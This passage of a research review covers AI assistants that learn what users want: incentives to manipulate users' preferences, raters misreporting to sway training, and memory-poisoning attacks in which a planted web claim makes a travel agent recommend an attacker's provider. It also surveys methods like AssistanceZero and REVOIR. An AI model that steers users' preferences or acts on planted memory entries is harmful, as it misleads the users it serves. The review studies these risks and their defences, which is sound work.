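Influence can become worthwhile and then stop being worthwhile as the horizon grows. In another of their examples, influencing someone loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then gains 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving her alone gains 1 point per step. Influence gives the higher total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

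### How much the examples prove

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They use simple examples, but these are enough to show that an objective can fail. They also assume the assistant already knows every reward function and how its actions affect the person, so removing the assistant's uncertainty about her would not solve the problem.

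The evidence for unwanted influence is stronger than the evidence for excessive caution. Carroll and colleagues rate each objective's behaviour in five examples. They consider the constrained objective's behaviour acceptable or roughly acceptable in all five, and ParetoUD's in four, and they find the fifth hard to judge. So in these examples, the two cautious objectives mostly lead the AI to do nothing where doing nothing is fine.

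Caution would do more harm when people want an assistant to change them. ParetoUD gives every version of a person a veto, including versions she would never want to become. If she wants help quitting smoking, a version of her who craves cigarettes could veto that help. The veto also extends to versions with preferences that the assistant could give her. A more persuasive assistant could produce more of these versions, so it might need more approvals before it could help.

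The cautious objectives also depend on what counts as doing nothing. A recommender always has to show something, so in the clickbait example Carroll and colleagues treat showing the news story as the default, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, "natural change" would mean permanent disillusionment, and the constrained objective would require the recommender to keep showing clickbait.

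Another example suggests that no general formula of this kind will work. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want that now but will be glad of it once she has energy. Carroll and colleagues model her case with the same rewards and transitions as Bob's, with nudging in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but wouldn't want the assistant to expose Bob to conspiracy theories. If those intuitions are right, an objective that uses only the rewards and the effects of actions must get one case wrong, because it has to treat both the same way.

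An assistant could still behave acceptably. Carroll and colleagues point out that people usually manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. But an assistant would need information that isn't in the paper's model to tell Bob from Diana.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Philosophers have studied a version of this problem in which a person's choice will change their values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew discusses someone deciding whether to adopt a child. The person's current values may favour staying childless, while the values they would have as a parent may favour adopting. Pettigrew proposes that the person treat themselves as a group of past, present and future selves, and choose by a weighted average of those selves' values.

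If a designer gave Bob's selves fixed, equal weights, the average would favour showing him conspiracy theories. Each one would score 0 (halfway between −100 and 100), while doing nothing would score −45. To prevent this, the designer would have to give original Bob about 65% of the weight. Averaging lets the designer compromise between selves, but the outcome depends on the weights and on the units of each self's rewards. If only selves who come to exist get any weight, an assistant can also gain support for a plan by creating selves who approve of it, an opportunity that a person choosing for himself may not notice.

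People who design nudges, which steer someone's choice without removing options, face a similar problem. One test of a nudge's legitimacy is whether the person approves of it afterwards. Paul and Sunstein object, as Pettigrew explains, that she may approve only because the nudge changed her values. The final objective fails with Bob for the same reason. Pettigrew uses his account of multiple selves to look for a better test.

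Ammann judges a change in values by how far the person determined it and could slow, stop or redirect it, not by whether the new values are good. For example, a man suspects that he is missing something in jazz, goes to concerts and gradually comes to love it. A woman comes to love it because a cult uses drugs and coercive persuasion on her. Both end up with the same taste, but he directed the process and could have stopped at any time.

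The model leaves out facts that matter, such as whether Diana hired the trainer to push her, whether she can turn off the nudges, and whether Bob knew how his feed was affecting him. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people can rate changes to their own preferences as well as what happens in the world. Diana might then approve of becoming more energetic, while Bob might object to becoming a conspiracy theorist, whatever he thought of it later.

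The test still leaves hard cases. Someone who comes to love jazz because a recommender kept showing her videos about it has less control over the change than the concertgoer but more than the cult member. An antidepressant can change what a patient wants without her directing the change, yet few people would object if she chose to take it. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems must avoid both manipulating people and preventing legitimate changes. The second requirement counts against any objective that locks in initial preferences.

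A designer can avoid some of these judgements by having the assistant serve the preferences someone would have if she were better informed. This helps when Alice changes her mind because she has learned something about nutrition. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it doesn't settle cases where values change through drift, choice or a transforming experience, because the new values are no better informed than the old ones. Becoming a parent may teach someone facts about children, but it may also simply make her care about different things.

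The cause of a change in preferences can matter more than when it happened. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should follow changes in moral judgement that come from careful thought, and that developers might want to ignore changes that don't. But a person's choices alone may not show which kind of change has occurred.

### A proposal with five limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems inevitably shape what people want, so designers should regulate the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They criticise ParetoUD for often recommending inaction. In their proposal, the assistant maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole period, subject to five requirements:

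- It must limit conflict between the person's layers of preference, such as immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- The person must broadly endorse what happened when she looks back at the end.
- It must limit how far and how fast her preferences move from where they would have gone otherwise.
- It must not make her more mistaken about facts that affect what she wants.
- It must keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants or when her preferences are unstable.

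The requirement about facts could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, since showing Bob false conspiracy theories would make him more mistaken, while a nudge to exercise need not make Diana more mistaken. That requirement wouldn't help Derek, who could know that poetry will make him unhappy. The requirement that he endorse the outcome might help him, because as an unhappy poet he would probably wish the assistant had left him alone.

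Looking back has the flaw that Paul and Sunstein identified, because the assistant may have produced the approval. Kanwal and Tran use it only as a limit, though, and the requirement on how far preferences may move restricts how much approval the assistant can manufacture. They write that requirement roughly as

Σ_t distance( average θ_t with the assistant, average θ_t under the baseline ) ≤ B

where B is the total influence allowed, and a separate limit applies at each step. The baseline needn't be the absence of an assistant. For a teaching system, it could be what a human tutor would have done.

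Comparing averages can miss an assistant's influence. Suppose θ places someone's politics on a scale from −1 to 1, and she would have stayed at 0 without the assistant. If the assistant pushed her to −1 or 1 with equal probability, the average would still be 0. The formula would give zero influence, although she was certain to become an extremist. Comparing the probability of each outcome with and without the assistant would detect the change.

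Kanwal and Tran haven't tested the proposal, and they leave the distance measure, the baseline and the size of each limit open. They acknowledge that these choices are partly value judgements. For example, a baseline of no intervention works well against manipulation, but it could stop an assistant from helping someone whose preferences are already developing into an addiction. Designers using the framework must make these judgements themselves and state them explicitly.

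A designer would also have to measure how a person's preferences change over months or years, and current methods are poorly suited to this. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) reports that most techniques and metrics for language models don't account for changing preferences. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds that researchers lack real-world benchmarks for long-term personalisation, and that systems still need a way to tell a passing interest in a new hobby from an expert's settled way of working.

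Better assistants may make this measurement more important. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that people are more likely to trust a system that matches their values well, and that this trust gives the system more power to change those values.

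## False information in the assistant's model of the person

An assistant may gain by changing what a person wants, but other people can also distort its model of her. Someone who shares the assistant with her might exaggerate, or an outsider might plant a false entry in its memory.

Alice herself has little reason to mislead an assistant that works only for her. If it knew her θ, it would choose the option she likes best, so a false report can't get her a better one. Someone who picks a less preferred option to teach the assistant, as in the office-supply game, isn't deceiving it if it expects her to teach. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) write in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that a lone person has an incentive to teach the robot her preferences as well as she can.

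That incentive depends on the assistant having a correct model of the person's behaviour. Suppose an hour is worth $40 to Alice, but her assistant halves every such figure because it assumes that travellers exaggerate. She then has to overstate the figure as $80 for the assistant to reach the correct one.

She may also want to mislead an assistant that doesn't share her payoff. If its objective includes its maker's commission on expensive tickets, she may do better by understating her budget. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) contrasts pure common interest with mixed motives, where trust and deception become problems. People who share an assistant have mixed motives even if the assistant has no interests of its own, because it serves the group while each of them wants the best result for herself.

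### When exaggeration pays

Suppose Alice and Bob share an assistant that plans their holiday and maximises the sum of their utilities. Alice cares only about museums and Bob only about the beach. One plan gives half of each day to museums and half to the beach, so it is worth 0.5 to each of them. The other gives three quarters of each day to museums and loses the rest to travel, so it is worth 0.75 to Alice and nothing to Bob. If both are honest, the assistant picks the first plan, because its total is 1 and the other's is 0.75.

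Now Alice claims to dislike the beach as much as she likes museums. According to her report, the balanced plan is worth nothing to her, so its total drops to 0.5. The assistant switches to the museum plan, and she gains 0.25 while Bob loses 0.5. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses these numbers to show that people can manipulate an existing training method.

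A better way of combining reports won't solve this in general. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that, roughly speaking, a system in which nobody ever gains by adjusting their report to other people's must let one person decide, allow only two outcomes, or choose by lottery between such systems. The theorem applies when reports affect people only through the system's decision. Fickinger and colleagues study what happens when people also face direct consequences from the preferences they claim.

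### The bandit game

In the multi-principal bandit game, a robot and several people choose repeatedly from a list of options. Each person knows what every option is worth to her, and her values add up to 1. The robot first lets people choose and carries out their choices. It sees what they choose but not how much they enjoy it. Then it makes a choice for everyone.

Suppose a robot cook for three housemates counts each person's most frequent choice as a vote and breaks ties at random. Alice values curry at 0.5, pasta at 0.4 and soup at 0.1. Bob votes for pasta and Carol for soup. If Alice votes honestly for curry, the three-way tie is worth 1/3 to her on average. If she votes for pasta instead, pasta wins, which is worth 0.4 to her.

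| What counts for Alice | She picks curry | She picks pasta |
|---|---|---|
| Only the robot's dinner | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| The dinner she picks and then the robot's | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Lying pays when her vote is only a claim, but not when she has to eat a pasta dinner to make it convincing.

One dinner isn't always enough. If curry is worth 0.5 to her, pasta 0.48 and soup 0.02, picking pasta is worth 0.96 in total and picking curry 0.83. But over 20 learning rounds, she would have to choose pasta at least 10 times to change her vote. That loses her 0.2 points, and the most she can gain from the robot's dinner is about 0.15. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a strategy that is honest in less than a fraction γ of rounds is always worse than an honest one if

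number of rounds > R ÷ ( (1 − γ) × Δ )

where R is the value of her favourite option and Δ is the gap between it and her next best. With γ at one half, this gives 50 rounds for Alice. The figure is higher than she needs because the proof allows for a lie that gains her the full value of her favourite dinner.

A follow-up of the same name by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) calculates how often a person can gain by lying when there are three voters and three options. If votes are only claims about what people value, she can gain whenever her second choice is worth more than 1/3, which is true for a third of all possible sets of values. If she also receives what she votes for once, the share falls to a ninth. The follow-up also tests a robot that learns from two people's routes through a grid. A computer quickly found the most effective misleading route, so the difficulty of working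 out a good lie offers little protection. The strategic person became honest only when she valued her own route more than 100 times as much as the robot's.

Even honest choices may not give the robot enough information. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The middle option has the highest total, but neither person would pick it first. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the robot carry out each person's choice only the first time she makes it, which gives her a reason to choose her next-favorite option afterward. In the worst case, the highest possible total still exceeds the total the robot achieves by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of options.

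People can give an AI misleading examples when doing so has no consequences for them. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016, and pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than 24 hours. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where anyone who writes a profane example faces consequences.

### Honest ratings in preference training

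People who rate a language model's answers usually face no such downside. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make one existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly by claiming a strong preference about something irrelevant. For example, she might gain slightly from answers that mention her hobby, and those answers might happen to be long, though nobody cares about length. By claiming a strong preference for long answers, she can outweigh everyone else's preference for accurate ones.

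A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value to the raters in the worst case. For example, a system that always follows one of ten raters gives no rater a reason to lie. But suppose that rater values answer A at 1 and answer B at slightly less, while the other nine value B at 1 and A at 0. The system picks A, for a total of 1, when B would have given almost 10.

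Their own method estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature of an answer and takes the median weight. If five raters weight length at −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, the median is 1. If the last rater claims 300 instead, the median is still 1, but the average jumps from 0.6 to 60. The method also plans for the least favourable weights that fit the data. A rater can still gain a little by lying because the weights are estimated from a limited number of comparisons, but the gain shrinks as she supplies more comparisons. The guarantee requires that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others, so it doesn't cover the cases that produce the 1/k limit.

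The median also discards how strongly people feel. If three raters weight length at −1 and two at +10, the median is −1 although the average is 3.4. Kleine Buening and colleagues expect the median to approach the average as raters are added. That happens if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but in a group split like this one, the gap remains however many raters are added.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes every strategyproof method as a kind of menu. Other people's reports determine which behaviours are on a rater's menu, and the system gives her the one her own report ranks highest, so lying can't get her one she likes more. One such method decides each query the way a randomly chosen person would. A single trained model can match this lottery's average effects, exactly or as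 closely as the designer likes.

This method also ignores how strongly people feel, and its worst-case loss has no limit. If nine people would each gain 1 point from some answer and a tenth would lose 20, the model should never give it, but the lottery gives it 90% of the time. This pattern didn't arise in the four sets of real human choices that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers, so they found only limited losses. Some of the 2,387 people who had compared language model answers were still worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

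They also prove that ordinary RLHF, which ignores who gave each rating, becomes strategyproof if raters never make errors and the model later faces the same mix of choices between pairs. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey, reports that raters can have an incentive to misreport, because RLHF resembles the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for every rival ranked below it. The results are compatible, because a rater can help her favourite by marking down its closest rival when a system picks one answer from many, but has no third answer to mark down when it only ever decides between two.

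### Checking raters against the facts

Some feedback concerns facts that a company can check later. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) studies workers who report on traffic or radio channels and may lie to gain influence. The platform gives more weight to workers whose reports prove accurate. The paper proves that this makes honesty a worker's best strategy, and that the platform's average loss per round, compared with relying on the most accurate worker, approaches zero. If the platform used the median report instead, that loss wouldn't disappear, because the median never gives the most accurate worker full weight. In a test with real radio data, a small language model did better when trained on reports weighted this way than on reports combined in five other ways.

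A sensor can check a traffic report, but it can't check whether Alice prefers a window seat. *Users as Annotators* (2025) therefore proposes a test for anonymous users, whom a company can't screen or bind by contract. The test shows users answers from two models, one known to be better, and counts a preference for the better model's answer as a sign of a reliable rater. It could also penalise someone who sincerely likes the weaker model's plainer style, and so remove the unusual preferences that the assistant needs to learn about.

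### False entries in memory

Rewarding honesty doesn't deter an outsider who wants to do damage or sell something. Such outsiders now target the profiles that many assistants keep of their users. In an example from the security company Forcepoint, reported in TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, a travel assistant reads a web page with a planted claim that ABC Travel Support is the official provider for emergency bookings. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends ABC.

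This error differs from a wrong guess about Alice's behaviour because she did nothing. Suppose the assistant's model of her contains the entry "Alice wants urgent bookings to go through ABC", and the assistant considers her statements 99% reliable. If it starts from even odds and assumes she wrote the entry, it becomes 99% sure that she wants this. If it allows a 10% chance that an outsider planted the entry, it becomes 90% sure, and with a 50% chance it becomes 66% sure. The assistant's confidence should depend on where each entry came from.

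Researchers have measured high success rates for such attacks:

- In a 2026 study at New Mexico State University, false entries got into assistants' memories about 98% of the time and later took effect about 60% of the time, according to Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory*.
- An earlier attack, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, planted entries more than 95% of the time in tests on three models and succeeded overall more than 70% of the time. TechRadar adds that a later paper attributes these figures to idealised conditions.

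A security specialist quoted in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* says that researchers have demonstrated most of these attacks so far and that criminals don't yet use them widely.

False entries in an assistant's memory are hard to catch because their effects can be delayed. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes 2,614 simulated attacks on assistants with memory. Some assistants behaved normally for much of the interaction, and tests that examined one step at a time could miss the attack until a later conversation.

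Forcepoint proposes storing each entry with its source, a risk score and a note of whether the user confirmed it. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* explains that the assistant could then reject or quarantine risky entries, or ask the user about them. It would also hold back any new entry that contradicts an old one. That check can't catch a false first entry about emergency bookings, because no earlier entry contradicts it. The New Mexico researchers report that their defence, which combines screening with stricter rules for managing memory, greatly reduced the success of their attack without making the assistant much less useful.

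Attackers can also corrupt the ratings that developers use for training. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe methods that tolerate a limited fraction of altered data. Most of these methods assume that the attacker only reverses people's choices. The survey on social choice suggests asking raters for more than a choice between two answers, and modelling their differences so that an attacker can't exploit the average. Such methods protect a model only if the attack stays within the assumed limits.

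### Correcting a wrong profile

Correcting a false entry can have a different effect from deleting it. Suppose the entry about ABC has made the assistant 99% sure that Alice wants to use ABC, and she tells it that she doesn't. If it treats her correction as one more statement that is 99% reliable, the correction and the entry cancel out, and its belief falls only to 50%. If she also deletes the entry, its belief falls to 1%. An assistant could get the same result by treating a correction as a replacement for the old entry.

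Deletion also has to cover whatever the assistant derived from the entry. If the assistant has already noted that Alice trusts ABC with her card details, removing the original entry doesn't remove that note. Deleting a rating also doesn't change a model that developers have already trained on it.

All of this depends on her noticing the error. She would probably spot a false entry about her favourite seat, but "ABC is the official provider" looks like something the assistant might have learned from her employer. The success rates above measure how often attacks fool an assistant, not how often someone reading her own profile would notice a false entry. A defence that asks her to confirm suspicious entries therefore needs testing with real users, because they may accept a plausible falsehood as readily as the assistant did.

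## How current assistants estimate and pursue what users want

Developers build most of today's assistants by taking a model that has learned to predict text, training it to imitate example answers, and then using RLHF or a variant of it to steer the model towards answers that people prefer. This process doesn't involve solving an assistance game, and *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that its last stage gives a model little reason to stay unsure about what its user wants. Researchers have since tried to add the missing parts of assistance games, some by making the games easier to solve and others by changing how they train or run language models.

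### What preference training leaves out

In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score r, chosen so that the scores predict the choices:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ ( 1 + exp( −( r(A) − r(B) ) ) )

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. The developers then train the assistant to give answers that score highly.

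Suppose 60% of the people who ask for a hotel near a conference want a cheap one and 40% want a quiet one, but none of them say which. If the raters are split in the same way, the cheap hotel gets a score 0.41 higher than the quiet one. The gap would be the same if every rater slightly preferred the cheap hotel but picked the quiet one by mistake 40% of the time, so the scores don't show that there are two groups. An assistant that maximises the score recommends the cheap hotel to everyone.

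The assistant could ask which hotel the user wants. Suppose 60% of users want the cheap hotel, the right hotel is worth 10 points to a user, the wrong one is worth 2, and answering a question takes 1 point of effort. Recommending the cheap hotel is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 points on average, while asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. But if raters judge only the assistant's next message, the majority who want the cheap hotel will prefer an immediate recommendation to a question.

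| | Assistance game | Typical preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One person's θ | A score fitted to many raters |
| Uncertainty about the person | A belief that changes with each of her actions | No explicit belief |
| What earns reward | The whole interaction | A single answer |
| Role of the person | A player who responds to the assistant | A source of ratings |

The right-hand column describes the training objective, and the trained model can do better than that objective suggests. The reward model scores each answer together with the request, so if Alice mentions that she sleeps badly, a quiet hotel can score higher for her. The model may also have learned from its example answers to ask questions, but preference training doesn't reward it for what it learns by asking.

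### Making assistance games cheaper to solve

Solving the assistance game itself would restore everything in the left-hand column, but the original method was practical only for tiny games. It replaces the two players with a single planner that chooses, at each step, an action for the robot and a rule that assigns the person an action for each possible θ. If she has three possible actions and there are six possible θs, the planner has to consider 3⁶ = 729 rules. With 20 θs, there are about 3.5 billion.

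*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids searching through these rules by planning backwards from the end of the game. When the planner evaluates a plan, it has already worked out how the robot would respond to anything the person might do. The person knows her own θ, so the planner can calculate her best action for each θ directly and discard every other rule. It then searches only over the robot's actions, and the solution is still optimal.

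One test used a cooking game in which the robot doesn't know which recipe the person wants. With two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. The new method also doesn't require the person to be perfectly rational. It works with any model of her behaviour in which her choices depend on the values of her actions, including the Boltzmann model.

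Larger games let the researchers see what the solutions look like. In one, the person wants either a sandwich (one portion of meat and two of bread) or tomato soup (one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes). The robot starts with the meat, which both recipes need. In the optimal solution, she adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but adding bread could leave the robot unsure which meal she wants, because both recipes use it.

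In their simulations, pairs that used such signals always made the right dish. When the person cooked as if she were alone and the robot interpreted her actions that way, pairs failed up to half the time. The researchers also varied the simulated person's behaviour without always updating the robot's model of her. Pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time if she taught, even when she made Boltzmann errors. If she didn't teach, they succeeded about 70% of the time when she was rational and 40% when she wasn't. In a pilot study that Malik and colleagues call very preliminary, people did seem to teach, but Milli and Dragan's data suggest that many people don't.

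### Building houses in Minecraft

Six recipes are far fewer than the things a person might want. Laidlaw and colleagues created a much larger assistance game in the block-building video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house together in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. The plan of the house is θ, which only the person can see, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Placing or removing a block earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses 1 point if it moves it further from the plan.

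The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but hardly helped when the plan was hidden. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. The best PPO assistant built about 7% of the house. One attempted fix rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

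Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, is based on AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess by simulating possible moves and their results. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules and can tell who has won. In the building game, the assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or whether a block is correct. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to make four predictions from everything that has happened so far:

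- which actions are worth considering
- how much reward is still to come
- which type of block belongs in each position
- what the person will do next

The predicted blocks are the assistant's belief about θ, and the predicted actions are its behaviour model. When it looks ahead, it samples the person's next action from the behaviour model and averages the reward over its belief. If it assigns a 70% chance to a position being wall, placing a wall block there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. With a simulated builder, the assistant completed 27% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when the researchers turned off lookahead after training, so most of the benefit must have come from what the network had learned.

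The simulated builder also had to resemble real people. The researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models of their behaviour. Two models maximised reward, one of them in an approximately Boltzmann-rational way. Both predicted people's actions poorly and built far faster than people did. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions much better but built too slowly. The best of these completed 71% of a house in 20 minutes, while people completed 95%. Combining imitation with planning produced a builder that predicted actions nearly as well and completed 91%. Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising builders did worst, which is more evidence that the usual models of human behaviour can be a poor choice for training assistants to work with people.

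The researchers then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times, once for practice and then once under each of four conditions, in random order. They rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Model trained to imitate an expert human assistant | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human assistant | 4.0 |

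People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and someone broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

This is the best evidence so far in this report that an assistant can solve a large assistance game and be useful to real people, but the game suits the method unusually well. The participants had a finished plan in front of them, so they knew exactly what they wanted and had no reason to change their minds. The candidate goals included every arrangement of blocks, and a program could score each block exactly. The study also has no comparison with an RLHF-trained assistant, partly because raters would struggle to judge a single move, such as a step to the left.

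Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers could train language models in the same way. Each possible θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play a user with one of these tasks in mind, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests that the program must pass. If the user can't see some of the tests, the assistant has a reason to fix bugs that she would never notice.

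An assistant trained like this could still gain by fooling the judge, though not by fooling the simulated user. The judge's verdict is also only an estimate of what a person with that task would want. Training only shapes how a network behaves in its training conversations. A network that asks good questions there might have learned to maintain something like a belief about θ, or it might have learned habits that fail with unfamiliar users.

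### Guarantees that require seeing the payoff

Unlike AssistanceZero, the algorithms by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues come with a guarantee about how close they get to the best joint policy, with the limit of about 63% mentioned earlier. In their game, the human and the assistant each act once per round. With 10 possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. The researchers show that the problem has diminishing returns, meaning that each addition to a set of choices helps less when the set is larger. Fast methods exist for problems with this structure, so the algorithms don't have to check every pair.

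The human and the assistant also have to coordinate without sharing their plans. They can do this if the human changes policy rarely, which gives the assistant time to adapt. Their total shortfall, measured against 63% of what the best pair of policies would have earned, then grows roughly as the number of rounds to the power of 3/4, so halving the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If they agree in advance on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, halving it takes only four times as many.

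However, the assistant in this model sees the reward after every round, though not the rewards its other actions would have produced. In the original assistance game, the assistant never sees the reward. A travel assistant that saw the reward would know how much each trip was actually worth to Alice. Her rating is only a report of that worth, and the assistant can influence the rating.

The guarantee also assumes that the human follows a particular learning algorithm, which Alice is unlikely to do. It allows her preferences to differ from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before the game starts, so the assistant can't change them. The researchers prove that learning to assist has fundamental limits if the preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

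### Rewarding a whole conversation

Other researchers keep the usual training methods for language models but change what they reward. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wants an engaging article. A model trained on single answers might write a good introduction and a good conclusion that don't fit together. Asking whether the conclusion should keep the introduction's tone would work better, but that question earns little reward if raters judge it on its own.

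In their method, another language model plays the user and continues the conversation after each possible reply. The reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

score = task success − penalty for length + interactivity rating

A language model rates interactivity. The simulated user has a fixed goal, and the task score measures how well the final result meets it.

The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. The prompted model sometimes asked unnecessarily.

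| Task | Prompted model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a document (similarity to the target text) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Writing code (tests passed) | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Solving hard maths problems (correct answers) | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 18.5% in performance across these three tasks, but the table shows absolute gains of only a few points. The interactivity rating for document editing rose much more, from 62 to 92, but the researchers had trained the model to raise this kind of rating.

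A study with 201 people is more persuasive. They wrote documents with an assistant, without knowing how it had been trained. Those who used the new model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. This suggests that people didn't mind the extra questions, at least when writing.

Rewarding later turns can also bring back an incentive to influence the user, because a model that plans ahead can benefit from changing what the user asks for next. The fixed goal in the simulation limits this incentive, since steering the user away from that goal lowers the task score. The interactivity rating doesn't limit it, because the rating doesn't depend on the goal.

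### Deciding whether to ask

An assistant can also work out the value of a question during the conversation, with no extra training. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, do this with a method called REVOIR, which treats the conversation as an assistance game. A language model carries out each step:

1. It writes down several things that the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation.
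2. It proposes possible questions and simulates how the user would answer each one under each interpretation.
3. It updates the weights after each simulated answer and estimates how good its best response would then be.
4. It asks the best question only if the expected result, minus the effort of reading and answering it, is better than acting now.

Under a simpler rule, the assistant would ask whichever question reduces its uncertainty most. Suppose it doesn't know which of four breakfasts Alice likes, and every hotel serves all four. Asking about breakfast would resolve 2 bits of uncertainty, while asking whether she wants a cheap or a quiet hotel would resolve just under 1 bit. The assistant would therefore ask about breakfast, even though her answer can't affect the booking.

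REVOIR also takes into account that the user may correct a mistake. In the hotel example, asking was worth 9 points and recommending the cheap hotel was worth 6.8. But if Alice can reply that she wants a quiet one, and this takes her 1 point of effort, recommending the cheap hotel first is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6 points, so the assistant should do that. If the assistant has already paid a nonrefundable deposit worth 5 points to her by the time she replies, recommending first is worth only 7.6 points, so it should ask.

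REVOIR was tested on ambiguous factual questions. In one condition, the assistant's first answer was final, and in the other, simulated users could correct it. REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when corrections were allowed. With GPT-5.4-mini, assistants using rules based on reducing uncertainty gave answers nearly as good as REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

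Another test of REVOIR used simulated household tasks in which a robot had to cook for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences when it had no examples of the person's preferences and 59% when it did. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44%, though it asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Even an assistant that always asked did about 6 percentage points worse than REVOIR, so asking more questions doesn't ensure that an assistant uses the answers well.

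Giving ordinary reasoning models more time to think didn't help them decide when to ask questions. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few above low reasoning effort, and other reasoning models showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues infer that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer instead of considering whether they have understood the request.

Language models simulated the users in all these tests. People who checked a sample agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. The researchers leave tests with real users to future work. Like any method that starts from a list of candidates, REVOIR assigns no value to asking about something the list leaves out, such as a dog. An open question could still lead a real user to mention the dog, but the simulated answers wouldn't include it, so REVOIR would underestimate the question's value.

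REVOIR considers only one question at a time, so it can also undervalue a question. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that some questions are useful mainly because the answer makes a later question worth asking. For example, learning that Alice isn't travelling alone may not change the choice of hotel, but it lets the assistant ask who is coming.

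Users also differ in how many questions they want. Someone in a hurry may want none, while someone booking a honeymoon may welcome several. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) therefore trains assistants to respond to numerical penalties that a developer can change, so the same assistant can ask more or fewer questions as needed.

A language model without such a method has to detect its own uncertainty, and experiments suggest that current models do this unreliably. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that process images and text on games in which a listener has to identify what a speaker is describing. The models were told to ask for clarification when uncertain, but they often failed to detect their uncertainty or to turn it into a suitable question.

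*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested models on a task where they had to place the piece that a user described. Three models asked questions more often when their beliefs were spread over more pieces, and nearly all their questions named the piece that they might confuse with another. But the spread of a model's beliefs didn't predict its mistakes well enough to be a reliable signal for when to ask.

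### Scoring answers for one person

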